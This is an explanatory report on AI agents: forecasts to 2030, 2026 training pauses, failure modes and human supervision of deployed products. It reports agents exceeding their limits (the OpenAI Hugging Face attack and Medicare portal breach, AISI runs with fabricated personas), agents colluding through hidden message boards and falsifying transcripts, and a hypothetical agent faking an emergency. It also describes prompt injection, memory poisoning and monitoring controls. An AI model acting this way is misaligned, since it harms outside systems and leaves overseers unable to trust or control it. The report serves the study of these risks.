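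Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. When one new task required models to design tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

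Models are improving at this work too. Newsroom America says newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". It does not explain how a design can be above the bar without being useful. Ratings by a few experts are also less precise than automatic scores, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

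OpenAI's success rates by type of work show that agents' reliability depends only partly on whether software can check the result. The figures below come from OpenAI, iXBT and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
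| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Agents score 69% on communication and 25% on the code in the last row, even though code is easier to test automatically than a written message. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because some categories overlap and their tasks may differ in length. But that code also has to fit into a large existing system, where a small mistake can affect many other parts, while a message to a colleague can be slightly wrong and still be useful.

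The number of things an agent must get right may therefore matter as much as whether a program can check them. A summary of the job history for flat 12 would still be useful to an officer if it left out the bin collection, but a leak repair needs the right cause, the right contractor, access to the flat above and a time when the tenant is awake. According to TechRadar, work that looks finished may contain errors that take considerable effort to correct, so an officer can still spend an afternoon fixing a job that the agent reported as complete.

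## How are these capabilities expected to develop by 2030?

Published forecasts for 2030 range from agents much like those of 2026 to systems that match people at nearly all computer-based work. They differ mainly on whether agents will become reliable on long tasks and whether systems will learn new skills from being used.

### How three earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI had already built GPT-4o when it presented the model in May 2024 and said a test version of the new voice mode would reach paying subscribers within weeks. A small group got it eleven weeks later, at the end of July, after a delay that OpenAI blamed on safety work and computing capacity. Most other Plus subscribers waited until September, live video came in December, and GPT-4o's own image generation came in March 2025.

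In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. The best agent then had a horizon of about an hour, so two more doublings would have raised it to about four hours by May 2026. That month, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours. METR had changed its set of tasks, but the change had far too small an effect to explain a fourfold gap.

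*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated how quickly agents would learn to use computers. The scenario, published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicted that agents would score 65% by mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks on a computer screen. Claude Opus 4.1, released that August, scored 44%, and Anthropic's models did not pass 65% until November. Progress in coding is therefore a poor guide to when an agent will be able to use a contractor's booking website.

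### Four scenarios for 2030

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up four scenarios, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce. They consider all four plausible and give no probabilities.

| Scenario | Agents in 2030 | Memory and learning | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but need detailed prompts, context and review | Cannot robustly form memories or learn skills | Passenger aircraft speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
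| Progress slows | Useful assistants that operate a computer and have limited dealings with people and services | Keep relevant memories and correct errors, but cannot robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that do many month-long digital tasks from high-level directions | Form and retrieve memories effectively, and learn on the job to some extent | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
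| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, and revise broad goals when circumstances change | Learn information and skills seamlessly during use | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios differ more clearly in how much an agent learns from use than in how long a task it can handle. If progress slows, the repairs agent could look up the June job and follow a diagnosis through, but it would handle its hundredth leak no better than its first until a developer supplied a better model. If progress continues, it would get better at handling leaks in these particular blocks. If progress accelerates, it might work out that the association keeps paying to repair the same pipe and propose replacing it.

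The stalled scenario assumes that existing methods stop producing gains after 2025. That has not happened in software, where METR's 50% horizon at least tripled between December 2025 and May 2026, though a stall could still begin later. Even in the accelerated scenario, most systems lag behind people at physical work.

### How far the task-length trend could go

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the length of tasks agents can do is doubling roughly every four months, and that if this trend holds, agents could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project use a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Bengio and colleagues use seven months, the average over the previous six years.

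The table shows how long the horizons would become if they doubled every four or seven months. The starting point is Claude Mythos Preview's horizons in May 2026, which were 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80%. A working week is 40 hours and a working month is 160.

| Software task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% success | October 2026 | February 2027 |
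| One month, 50% success | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One week, 80% success | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One month, 80% success | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

Even at the slower rate, the projection reaches month-long software tasks before 2030. The first date in the table has already passed, but METR's tasks cannot show whether it was correct because they give no reliable figures above 16 hours.

Bengio and colleagues expected AI agents to complete software projects lasting hours by 2027–2028 and days by the end of the decade, both with an 80% success rate. Claude Mythos Preview's four-hour result came ahead of that schedule. Bengio and colleagues warn that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many workplaces, and that the test tasks don't include missing information, limited resources or coordination among agents.

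Evidence from real work suggests a slower rise. In the rough curves drawn earlier through OpenAI's research data, the point of 80% success rose from 13 minutes in March 2026 to 16 minutes in October. At that rate, it would double about every two years and reach an hour only around the middle of 2030. With so few data points, that date could easily be wrong by years, but the difference from Anthropic's extrapolation is very large.

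Forecasts of faster progress often assume that AI will speed up its own development. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that developers would soon make as much progress in two years as they made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists skilled at forecasting. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform researchers on month-long projects.

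### The case for slower progress

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that a language model's errors compound from token to token. The pᵗ formula applies the same reasoning to an agent's steps, but it is too pessimistic when the agent tests its work and corrects its mistakes. The rise in the length of tasks agents can complete is strong evidence that they can recover from many errors.

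LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a machine needs a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions without generating every word or pixel. This argument is harder to test with software tasks, and METR's results neither support nor refute it. An agent could become excellent at booking contractors and remain poor at predicting how water travels through a ceiling. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that LeCun still did not expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence.

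In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" because of cost. His 2025 essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains part of the problem. If an agent produces 100,000 tokens in one attempt at a task, reinforcement learning that rewards only success or failure gets at most one bit of information from the attempt, whereas in initial training on text the model learns something from nearly every token. Longer tasks therefore give less information for the same computation. Branching attempts and rewards for individual steps can recover some of the loss, but nobody has shown that they will do so efficiently for tasks that last weeks.

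### What multimodal models still need

An and colleagues want multimodal models to develop into what they call native world models, which would process continuous visual and audio input, keep track of a situation over long periods and act as events happen. They give no dates but name several unsolved problems.

Most unified models still use different training objectives for text and images, and it is unclear whether a single objective could work for both without reducing the quality of either. A harder problem is that long videos with matching sound, transcripts, actions and reasoning are scarce. A good training example for a repairs agent would be a recording of a whole boiler repair, with the engineer's explanation and a log of every adjustment. Models that watch and listen continuously also need examples of when to speak, which ordinary captions do not provide.

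Reinforcement learning is hard to extend to generated pictures, sound and video. A program can test code by running it, but developers have no equally reliable way to check whether a video follows its instructions. An et al. therefore expect developers to put much more work into models that score these outputs.

The compute needed to process long videos may fall sooner. ResAdapt, a method that uses more tokens for the informative parts of a video, removed over 90% of the visual tokens while processing 16 times as many frames. A 90% cut would reduce the earlier example of a ten-minute video from 153,600 tokens to about 15,000. An and colleagues also propose adding other inputs, such as depth and touch, and tests that penalise a model when its description of a scene doesn't match its drawing of it.

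### What must change before systems learn from use

An agent that learns continuously must decide which experiences to learn from. Han and colleagues say that software that writes memories should distinguish lasting facts, passing preferences, temporary task states and uncertain observations, and lower its confidence when new evidence conflicts with old. They want researchers to judge these decisions by how well the agent performs on much later tasks. For the repairs agent, that means judging the June note by the agent's performance in October.

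They also want retrieval to go beyond finding similar text. The system would identify what kind of memory a task requires, find candidates, and check their dates and sources before giving them to the model. Visual memories would keep a link to the original image, so the repairs agent could look again at the shadow it once recorded as damp.

Learning skills is also risky because an agent can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose it sends a plumber to deal with a stain, and the stain fades because the weather has turned dry. If the agent saves "send a plumber" as its procedure for stains, it will repeat a useless repair with more confidence each time. Han and colleagues recommend regular reviews of stored memories and a way to withdraw a learned skill.

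Deletion is another obstacle if learning changes the model's weights. Entries in an external store are easier to delete, but storing a note about the pipes in a block does not necessarily make an agent better at diagnosing leaks. Han and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent has learned anything by removing, delaying or corrupting its memories and measuring whether its work gets worse.

### Money, power and data

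Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Developers have been increasing training computation about fivefold a year, which they can continue only while investors pay for it. Investors were willing to pay but nervous in November 2026, when Anthropic went public. It raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, then settled at around $1.3 trillion.

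Electricity is less likely to stop growth before 2030. At current growth rates, the largest training runs that year would need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues think the United States is building enough capacity for runs of about 10 gigawatts, which would not cover the top of that range. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

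High-quality public text amounts to about 10¹³ tokens, and some training sets are already approaching that size. Video could add 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, though a frame usually carries less meaning than a paragraph. Models can also generate their own training data when software can check the answers, as in mathematics. In strategic planning and other work that is hard to check, errors can build up as each model is trained on the previous model's output.

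Long tasks also slow research. If an experiment takes six weeks to show whether a change to an agent helped, a team that runs its experiments one after another gets only eight or nine results a year.

Organisations may take years to adopt what developers build. Bengio and colleagues report that medical systems with expert-level accuracy in research often need three to five more years for approval, integration and training. They also name limited expertise and high integration costs as obstacles for smaller firms, and a housing association could face both.

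### The training pauses of 2026

Some delays in 2026 were deliberate. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI now blocks internet access during this training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and had not verified its repairs.

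Anthropic's delay was still in force in early December. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed initial training of its next model until at least January, and that no security incident prompted the decision. According to UA.News, smaller research projects continue, dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

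Anthropic has also withheld some newer models from general release until its safeguards against misuse improve. It still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders cannot check the training delay, because Anthropic is the only source for the old and new dates. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so there probably was some delay.

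These pauses are short compared with the differences between forecasts. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a six-week delay makes it about a fifth shorter on any given date than it would be without the delay, and an 11-day delay makes it about 6% shorter.

Rules that apply to every new model could have a larger effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic, which he heads, will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, except for safety research. Tech Trenches reports that he wants Congress to make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed adjustable limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Both were still proposals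 in early December.

### Observations that would favour either view

The strongest evidence for the fast view would be agents that complete week-long tasks 80% of the time by early 2028, in tests where information is missing and the agents must coordinate with people. Companies' records of real work should also show that the length of tasks agents complete 80% of the time is growing from minutes to hours. The best evidence for continual learning would be an agent that improves over several months while its model stays the same, then loses the improvement when researchers remove its memory.

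The slow view would be more plausible if agents sometimes completed longer tasks but remained dependable only on work that takes people less than half an hour. Ord's argument in particular would be stronger if training runs that cost ten times as much brought only small gains. LeCun's would be stronger if agents kept improving at software but still failed to predict simple physical events. A slowdown during a training pause would be weak evidence for either argument unless it continued after training resumed.

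## What goes wrong when perception, memory and action are combined?

Many of the repairs agent's mistakes would be easy to correct if somebody noticed them straight away. Combining perception, memory and action makes early correction less likely, because the agent can act on a mistake months after the evidence against it has gone. The combination also gives outsiders more ways to mislead an agent, since text it reads today can affect what it does months later. In 2026, OpenAI and the British government disclosed that agents had attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to touch. Those agents were running in training or tests with fewer safeguards than public products have, so the incidents are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it.

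### How a misread photograph turns into a repair

Suppose a tenant in flat 20 sends a photograph of her hallway to ask about a loose light fitting, and the agent mistakes a shadow for damp, as in the first section. The dates and notes below are invented.

| Date | What the agent does | What it records | What could still expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Reads the photograph | "Dark patch, probably damp" | The photograph, which is still in the context window |
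| 3 October | Saves a note | "Damp, hallway, flat 20" | The photograph, if the association kept it |
| 1 December | Consolidates its notes | "Recurring damp in flats 20 and 22" | The old notes and transcripts |
| 20 January | Books a contractor | "Damp treatment booked, flat 20" | The contractor, if he inspects the wall first |
| 27 January | Files the invoice | "Damp treated, flat 20" | A new inspection, which nobody has a reason to order |

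Turning the photograph into words removes most of the evidence. The first reply includes "probably", but the saved note does not, and an officer who reads the note in January has nothing to check it against. The same can happen with video, because some of the memory systems that Han and colleagues survey cut long recordings into events and store a caption for each. They suggest asking who decides what any memory system stores, and how confident the system must be before storing it. In this case the agent decided what to store, and it did not have to meet any confidence threshold.

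Memory also lets an agent rely on a mistake when the person who could have caught it is absent. The tenant could have corrected the word "damp" on 3 October, but she isn't in the January conversation where the agent uses the note. By then, deleting the note would not be enough, because the agent has already used it to write the entry about both flats.

The association can't always undo an action, and the record of a booking can look like new evidence of damp. Suppose one in five such photographs shows damp, and the model reports damp in 90% of those and 10% of the others. After one report, the chance of damp is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If somebody later counts the booking as a second, independent report with the same accuracy, the chance appears to be 95%, although nobody has looked at the wall again.

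### Acting on a mistaken belief

In July 2026, a similar chain of errors occurred at OpenAI, involving documents instead of photographs. The company was running agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to use a given weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to leave messages for each other.

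Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained the flag. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents posted their conclusion on a shared message board, and agents that arrived later relied on it. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

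According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents had found the correct flag days earlier, and the attack did not raise their scores. They had read the paper correctly but wrongly assumed that OpenAI's copy of the test worked the same way. The repairs agent would make a similar mistake if it correctly read the plumbing plan of the block next door and assumed that the plan also applied to the block it was working on.

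An agent can also misread a picture or screen. The web agent described earlier applied its changes to the wrong person because a slow page still showed another user's profile. Neither case shows how often a misreading leads to a harmful action.

### Hostile instructions in what the agent reads

A model receives the user's request, a contractor's web page and a tenant's attachment as tokens in the same context window. Developers train models to give priority to instructions from the user and the developer, but this training is not fully reliable. An outsider can therefore influence the agent by putting instructions in material it will read, an attack called prompt injection. The instructions can also be in images or sound if the model handles them. A chatbot that follows injected instructions gives a bad answer, but the repairs agent could send a tenant's address to a stranger.

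Microsoft's 2026 *Digital Defense Report*, an annual survey of security threats, includes 90 days of attack data from AI systems running on the company's Azure cloud. According to Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human Who Answers*, malicious links passed through the output of models and tools made up 52% of the attack activity, attempts to bypass safety rules 16%, abuse of tools and agents 12%, and abuse of identities and credentials 10%. These are shares of the attacks Microsoft observed, so they don't show how many succeeded or how common attacks are among all uses.

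In the Hugging Face incident, an agent gave way to an instruction from a source with no authority. It had concluded in its written reasoning that it should not run code on Hugging Face's real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. A repairs agent could face the same problem if it received an email that appeared to be from the housing manager and read "approved, book today".

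### Memory poisoning

An ordinary hostile instruction has to work during the conversation in which the agent reads it. Memory poisoning plants an entry that can influence the agent after the original context has gone, when the user is less aware of it (Microsoft, 2026).

Some of the attackers are companies looking for customers. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicks one, the hidden text tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft's researchers found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. They counted attempts, so the figures don't show how many assistants saved the instructions to memory.

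If a damp-proofing firm did this to the repairs agent, the officer would see only a series of valid bookings. Somebody would notice the problem only by comparing many bookings and seeing that one firm was getting most of the work.

It is unclear how common memory poisoning is compared with other attacks. The ten main takeaways that Microsoft (2026) published with the *Digital Defense Report* cover attacks on AI systems but do not mention memory poisoning. The four categories in the Azure data account for about 90% of the activity, so memory poisoning made up at most about a tenth if Microsoft counted it separately. But Microsoft may have counted it under another category, since a poisoned entry can begin as a hostile instruction.

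### Personal information in the wrong setting

An agent can also do harm when its memory is accurate and no one is attacking it. The repairs agent's notes record that the tenant in flat 12 has asthma and works nights, and both facts help it schedule repairs. If it repeats them to the neighbour upstairs to explain why a plumber needs access on Thursday afternoon, it has told him about her health and when her flat is likely to be empty. The agent is allowed to read the notes and to message the neighbour, so checking each permission separately would not prevent the disclosure.

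Han and colleagues favour storing a memory's source, scope and retrieval conditions along with the fact. If the asthma note had the scope "repair priority only", software could keep the note out of the context when the agent writes to neighbours. A scope on the note about working hours would be harder to enforce, because a message such as "please come after noon, she'll be asleep" reveals that she works nights without quoting the note.

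According to OpenAI, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The incident is some evidence that agents can move private material into a public place. It did not test personal data, so it is weaker evidence about how agents handle information about a person's health or working hours.

### How the Hugging Face incident developed

The behaviour began in training, two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent left a note in an internal service that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note or file as external memory and others discovered it.

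By late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders responsible for handling a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such warnings. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board. The model's tendency to write notes had grown during training, and erasing the notes had not changed it.

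From 11 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about a separate intrusion into its research systems. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Several conditions were unusual:

- The assigned task was itself to break into software, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release.
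- OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses in public products, and its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not cover these runs.
- The agents most involved used a very large amount of reasoning on each task.
- OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

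Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Roughly 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but not all of them had refused. Wijk and colleagues found that by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An officer who supervises an agent through its activity log therefore needs a log that the agent cannot alter. The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable", and did not check OpenAI's separate report.

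OpenAI responded by isolating risky work more strictly and restricting internet access. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

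OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That test may overstate the monitor's performance, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. The changes also did not prevent the unauthorised internet access that led to the training pause in September.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Another internal OpenAI agent broke into a government website while working on an ordinary research question about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

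When a Medicare web portal refused some of an OpenAI agent's requests, the agent found a way around the refusals, according to the government's account in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The data it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

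The agent lacked the safeguards that public products usually have, but many people could ask an agent a similar question. The incident therefore weakens the argument that agents break into systems only when given a hacking task.

The breach also took a long time to come to light. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, but the company did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September, 83 days after the breach happened. The agency's staff first saw the email the following afternoon. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without that email. He said OpenAI had learned to notify affected organisations even when it had only partial information.

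By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Its review of past activity covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs over $500,000 a day, which few organisations that deploy agents could afford.

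### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. AISI's figures imply the following split:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
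|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to place hostile instructions where other AI systems might read them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says several attempts failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant.

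About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs involved unsanctioned actions, but this is not a reliable estimate of the model's general behaviour. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and used accounts and instructions which that agent had left behind. This material served as memory for the later agents, as also happened at OpenAI.

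AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they did not have to escape from their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt only partly explains their behaviour.

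About three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI is now adding checks that each task is solvable and monitoring that can block actions during a run. Its staff will also have to justify internet access for each test.

### How much test incidents say about ordinary use

Most agent use is probably much safer than these incidents suggest. AISI and OpenAI were testing how well models could attack software, with safeguards removed, and some of the tasks were impossible. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, using ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered billions of training and evaluation runs,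 so serious incidents may be a tiny fraction of the total.

The repairs agent also has an easier job. A contractor can fix most leaks, and most bookings can be cancelled. If the agent can use only the booking system and a messaging tool, and needs approval to spend more than £500, its usual mistake will be a wasted visit.

The hundredfold reduction is less informative without the starting rate. If 5% of runs compromised something before the reduction, 0.05%, or one in 2,000, would do so afterwards. At that rate, a service running 1,000 jobs a month would average one compromise every two months. The rate for a repairs service should be much lower, because booking a plumber gives an agent far less reason to attack a server than ExploitGym does, but nobody has measured it.

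The lack of reports from ordinary use is also weak evidence, because such incidents can go unnoticed for months, as the Medicare breach did. A housing association with no security team could easily miss something similar.

The rates in the tests are therefore a poor guide to a repairs service, but some of the same conditions occur there. A contractor's website may refuse a login, or another company's agent may send a message that looks like an approval. Permissions can also outlast the job they were for. Mondaq reports a warning from Microsoft that agents build up access that organisations rarely revoke. An agent with old permissions can do damage without breaking into anything.

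Impossible tasks occur in ordinary work too. Suppose the officer tells the agent to get a leak specialist to flat 12 this week, but every specialist is busy until Monday. If the agent can report that and stop, the tenant waits a few days. If it has learned that only a completed booking counts as success, it may describe the leak as an emergency to get an earlier visit, and that false claim then goes into the flat's job history.

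## How are deployed agents used, and can people supervise them?

Before a false emergency claim enters flat 12's job history, an officer can catch it when the agent asks for approval, while the agent is working, or when she reviews the finished job. Most agent products let her stop the agent if she sees a problem, but she may not notice it. In one small experiment, reviewers missed nearly half of an agent's wrong answers, even with an interface designed to help them.

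### The controls in 30 agent products

Staufer and colleagues selected 30 of 95 candidate products for their index, published in February 2026. Each product needed the four properties described earlier and had to be open to the public and usable without software engineering skills. It also had to meet at least one measure of significance, such as drawing 10,000 searches or coming from a company worth at least $1 billion.

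The researchers recorded 45 facts about each product from public documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four products.

| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy level | Safety facts with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 | 42 of 96 |
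| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 | 24 of 40 |
| Business workflow platforms | 13 | L1 to L2 while staff design an agent, often L3 to L5 once it runs | 69 of 104 |

The user's role on a workflow platform can vary across nearly the whole scale, from directing the work (L1) to only observing it (L5). Staff choose the triggers and permissions when they build an agent, and the finished agent starts whenever an email arrives or a database changes. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run without approval.

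Browser agents gave people the least opportunity to step in. Users of Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent could not easily intervene or redirect the work during a run. Four browser agents requested approval only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Three command-line agents requested approval before sensitive operations such as editing a file. Five of the 30 products had a "watch mode" that let users follow critical actions live.

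Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others that act autonomously had no documented stop control, and some business platforms only let users stop all agents at once. A housing association using such a platform would have to stop the agents handling urgent boiler repairs to prevent another agent from making a bad booking.

Across all three types, 135 of the 240 safety entries were blank. A blank means that the researchers found no public information, so the developer may have a safeguard it has not described, but buyers can't check it. Safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, had been published for only four agents. For the rest, a buyer would have to infer how the agent behaves with tools and memory from tests of the model, which may have been run without either.

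The index describes the products as of 31 December 2025, and their controls may have changed since. OpenAI's workspace agents and ChatGPT Work, which can continue for hours without the user, both came later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history in early 2026. The index's counts are therefore a poor guide to what any one product offers now, but its questions about approval, stopping and monitoring are still worth asking a supplier.

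### What people do with agents

The most detailed public evidence on everyday use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software through the company's programming interface, and full sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code. The interface data cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably link a customer's calls into a complete task. It can follow Claude Code tasks from start to finish, but nearly all of them are programming.

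Software engineering accounted for almost half of the tool calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and online shopping each made up no more than a few per cent. A repairs agent is therefore an unusual case, and most of what Anthropic learned about supervision comes from people whose work is easier to test than building repairs.

Anthropic measured the length of Claude's turns. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Because the growth was steady across model releases, Anthropic thinks users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed.

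Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, but the evidence is weak. The company compares its turn lengths with METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, while acknowledging that the two are not directly comparable. METR estimates that the model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. A 50% chance of failure would also be a good reason to limit an agent's autonomy.

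Use has grown since then. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, up to April 2026, and reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is too much work for anyone to read every step closely.

### Why automatic approval and interruptions both rise

Claude Code asks for permission before each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

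Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Suppose the repairs officer has to approve each action. If the agent proposes sending a plumber to flat 12 and she objects, she can refuse without interrupting it. If she has switched on automatic approval, she has to interrupt the agent to make the same objection. She could be paying as much attention in both cases, but only the second adds to the interruption rate.

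This is plausible, but the two averages don't establish it. Anthropic does not report whether the interruptions happened in the sessions with automatic approval, so the interruptions and the automatic approvals could come from different people. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users also interrupt for mixed reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. A higher interruption rate therefore only partly reflects people catching mistakes.

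The rise in automatic approval may also exaggerate how much individuals change. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might have approved actions automatically from the beginning.

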